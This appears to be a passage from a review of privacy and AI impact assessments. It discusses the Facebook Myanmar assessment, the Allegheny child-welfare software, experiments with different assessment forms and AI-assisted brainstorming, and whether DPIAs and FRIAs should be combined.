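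Their main example is a human rights impact assessment of Facebook's role in Myanmar, which the company commissioned in 2018. More than 650,000 Rohingya had fled from Myanmar to Bangladesh, and Facebook was accused of helping to spread hatred against them. The consultants listed effects on rights such as security and privacy. Under security, they noted that accounts used to spread hate speech or incite violence "may not be identified and removed". This is accurate, but it describes a failure of moderation and leaves out the people who were driven from their homes. According to Metcalf and colleagues, the report did not mention the refugee crisis, and it used the word "genocide" only twice, both times in passages about Facebook's helpful role. Still, the assessment and public pressure together led Facebook to remove the commander-in-chief of Myanmar's army from the platform.

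The second example is software that helps officials in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. It predicts whether someone will report the child again if officials take no action, and whether the child will be placed in foster care if they do. These events are decisions by neighbours, officials and judges, not abuse itself. If those people treat poor or black families more harshly, the software learns to do so too. An assessor who measured only the accuracy of the predictions could rate the software highly even though it repeats the bias.

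Both cases share an underlying circular problem, which Metcalf and colleagues call the "assessor's regress". People rely on an assessment to find the harms, but they must already know the harms to judge whether it found enough of them. Wuyts's recall figures for LINDDUN had the same limit.

The weakness of self-assessment does carry over from the PIA. Metcalf and colleagues criticise PIAs because the agency assesses its own effects on privacy and then declares the assessment adequate. Over time, organisations that judge themselves can come to define what the law requires of them, and a wider subject gives them more to define. In *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, Watkins, Moss and colleagues describe deciding what to count as an ethical choice that puts some concerns and communities ahead of others.

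Clarke found a clear example of such a choice in the technology assessment guidance from the US Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress. The word "risk" appears only once in the 60 pages, and "safeguards" does not appear at all. "Mitigation" appears often, but it refers to overcoming obstacles to a technology's adoption.

Metcalf and colleagues would keep assessments, but they want several kinds of experts and the people affected to agree on what to measure, and an outside body to have the power to demand changes. No group could do this alone, because regulators lack contact with the affected communities, companies have an interest in the result, and independent investigators can't see inside the system. Outsiders can still achieve a good deal. After researchers showed that commercial face recognition was least accurate for women with dark skin, a follow-up found that the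 products they had tested were significantly less biased than those they hadn't tested.

A court could be another outside body. In *Taking Algorithms to Courts* (2023), Metcalf, Moss and colleagues argue that a duty to carry out assessments could give the public procedural rights, even over harms that judges don't currently recognise. People would need standing to sue, and a chance to see and contest the documents. EPIC lost suits over missing PIAs because it lacked standing, which shows how little the duty helps outsiders who can't enforce it.

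### Trials of AI impact assessments

*Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) provides some experimental evidence on how much the choice of questions matters. Johnson and Heidari had 38 university students, who all knew some machine learning, complete real assessment forms during one 80-minute online class in March 2023. The students worked in teams of three or four, and each played a machine learning scientist, a product manager or a representative of the users.

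The teams assessed an imaginary AI system that could hold realistic video conversations. For half the teams, the company planned to use it for first interviews with job applicants. For the rest, customers could decide what to use it for. Each team got one of three forms: Canada's questionnaire, one from a council of US federal information officers, or Microsoft's. The students answered the same questions before and after the exercise.

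| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concern about generative AI, out of 5 | 4.00 | 4.32 |
| Excitement about it, out of 5 | 4.11 | 3.94 |
| Responsibility of machine learning experts, out of 5 | 4.24 | 4.50 |

Half the students also changed their minds about which of seven values was most urgent for their product. Some raised subjects that nobody had listed beforehand, such as job losses, and more of them proposed specific remedies.

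The forms strongly influenced which harms the students noticed. Microsoft's form had a prompt about stereotyping, and five students who used it added stereotyping to their main concerns, while no one with another form did. Only the American form had a question about children, and several students who used it went on to mention children. This is what Metcalf and colleagues would predict. It also suggests that giving members of a team different forms would be an easy improvement.

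Students assessing the general-purpose version also ran into the boundary problem. Whichever of the three forms they used, they found that parts didn't fit, and those with the Canadian form, which has a section on the system's intended use, were especially likely to notice. Several also couldn't understand how the Canadian form turned their answers into a score. One wanted to go back through the finished form to see which answers would have produced a lower score. That feature could help a team find a safer design, but it could also help them lower the score by changing their answers without changing the design.

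Johnson and Heidari present these results as preliminary. They ran no tests of statistical significance, and the students had no real product, employer or deadline. Every team used a form, so some of the changes may have come from discussing the product. Discussion alone doesn't explain the results for stereotyping and children, so the influence of the questions is the most convincing result.

Later studies used stricter comparisons. In *AI LEGO* (2025), two raters scored the severity and likelihood of the harms participants had identified, without knowing which tool the participants had used. *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners* (2024) used eight practitioners and five compliance experts instead of students, and compared a report on a real system with a generic report.

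The largest of these trials is Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia's *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026). In ten workshops, 54 people listed the benefits, risks and remedies of an AI system, some with an AI assistant and some without. For a chatbot companion, the teams used either a blank canvas or one of two structured methods: drawing a futures wheel, or describing what a particular person affected by the system would see, hear, think and feel. Both structured methods clearly did better than the blank canvas. This supports giving assessors some structure, although these two methods come from futures studies and design, not from the PIA.

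The AI assistant's value depended on the subject. For the chatbot, teams with the assistant produced 242 ideas, compared with 163 from teams without it, and independent raters found the assisted teams' ideas more plausible. For software that allocates donated kidneys, the assistant hardly improved the quality of ideas, apart from some more distinctive risks and more effective remedies. The risks people came up with on their own were more often long-term or about society, while the AI's were mostly about the limits of the model. Some participants admitted that they became less critical of its suggestions when time was short.

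In the chatbot workshops, the people with AI help listed more risks but were less anxious about the product and more willing to recommend it. The classroom students had become more worried. Feelings after an assessment are therefore a poor measure of its quality. The raters' scores have limits too, because the raters judged whether a risk sounded plausible and severe, and no one could check whether it would happen.

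### One assessment or several?

An organisation using AI may now need a DPIA, a FRIA and a security review of the same system. The 26 professionals interviewed disagreed about whether to combine them. Only five had carried out a FRIA. Sixteen gave views on it, and eight discussed building it on a DPIA. One argued that widening the DPIA would "save money and time", but added that the two are not identical, since a DPIA concerns the processing of personal data and a FRIA concerns an AI system.

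Several participants in the study worried about the growing number of assessments. One called the result "assessment fatigue" and described the FRIA as "just one more thing to do". Tired staff are likely to copy old answers, which could also make the DPIA worse. Another participant welcomed the extra work, arguing that people in IT are very reluctant to do the right thing unless someone makes them.

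The interviewers also raised the idea of a single "holistic" assessment covering privacy, security, human rights and whatever else applies. Of the 23 interviewees who discussed it, 8 mentioned benefits and 13 mentioned difficulties.

| For one combined assessment | For separate assessments |
|---|---|
| Staff describe the system once | A combined form could run to 100 pages or a thousand questions |
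| The team can see how one risk makes another worse | The analysis may become too general to help anyone build the system |
| Managers get an overview of everything that is going on | Specialists work in different teams, and it is hard to get them all into one room |

The researchers think the main obstacle is finding people who can do the work, because few teams understand privacy, security and human rights equally well. A combined assessment would also be hard on small companies and on the regulators who would have to review all of it. They conclude that assessments should be "integrated but modular".

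One participant's organisation already works roughly this way. It uses one process for the GDPR and for DORA, the EU's rules on the digital resilience of financial firms, but judges the consequences separately under each. The same division would suit the school's exam software. Staff would describe the software, the recordings and the pupils once. The data protection officer would then examine the recordings, while a teacher who knows the pupils with tics would examine the risk of false accusations, and the two would meet before the head teacher decided. They might find that deleting recordings after a day protects privacy but leaves an accused pupil without the evidence to appeal.

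A shared file like this saves less effort if a regulator later demands a separate document. The researchers say authorities still need to confirm whether combined assessments would count as compliance.
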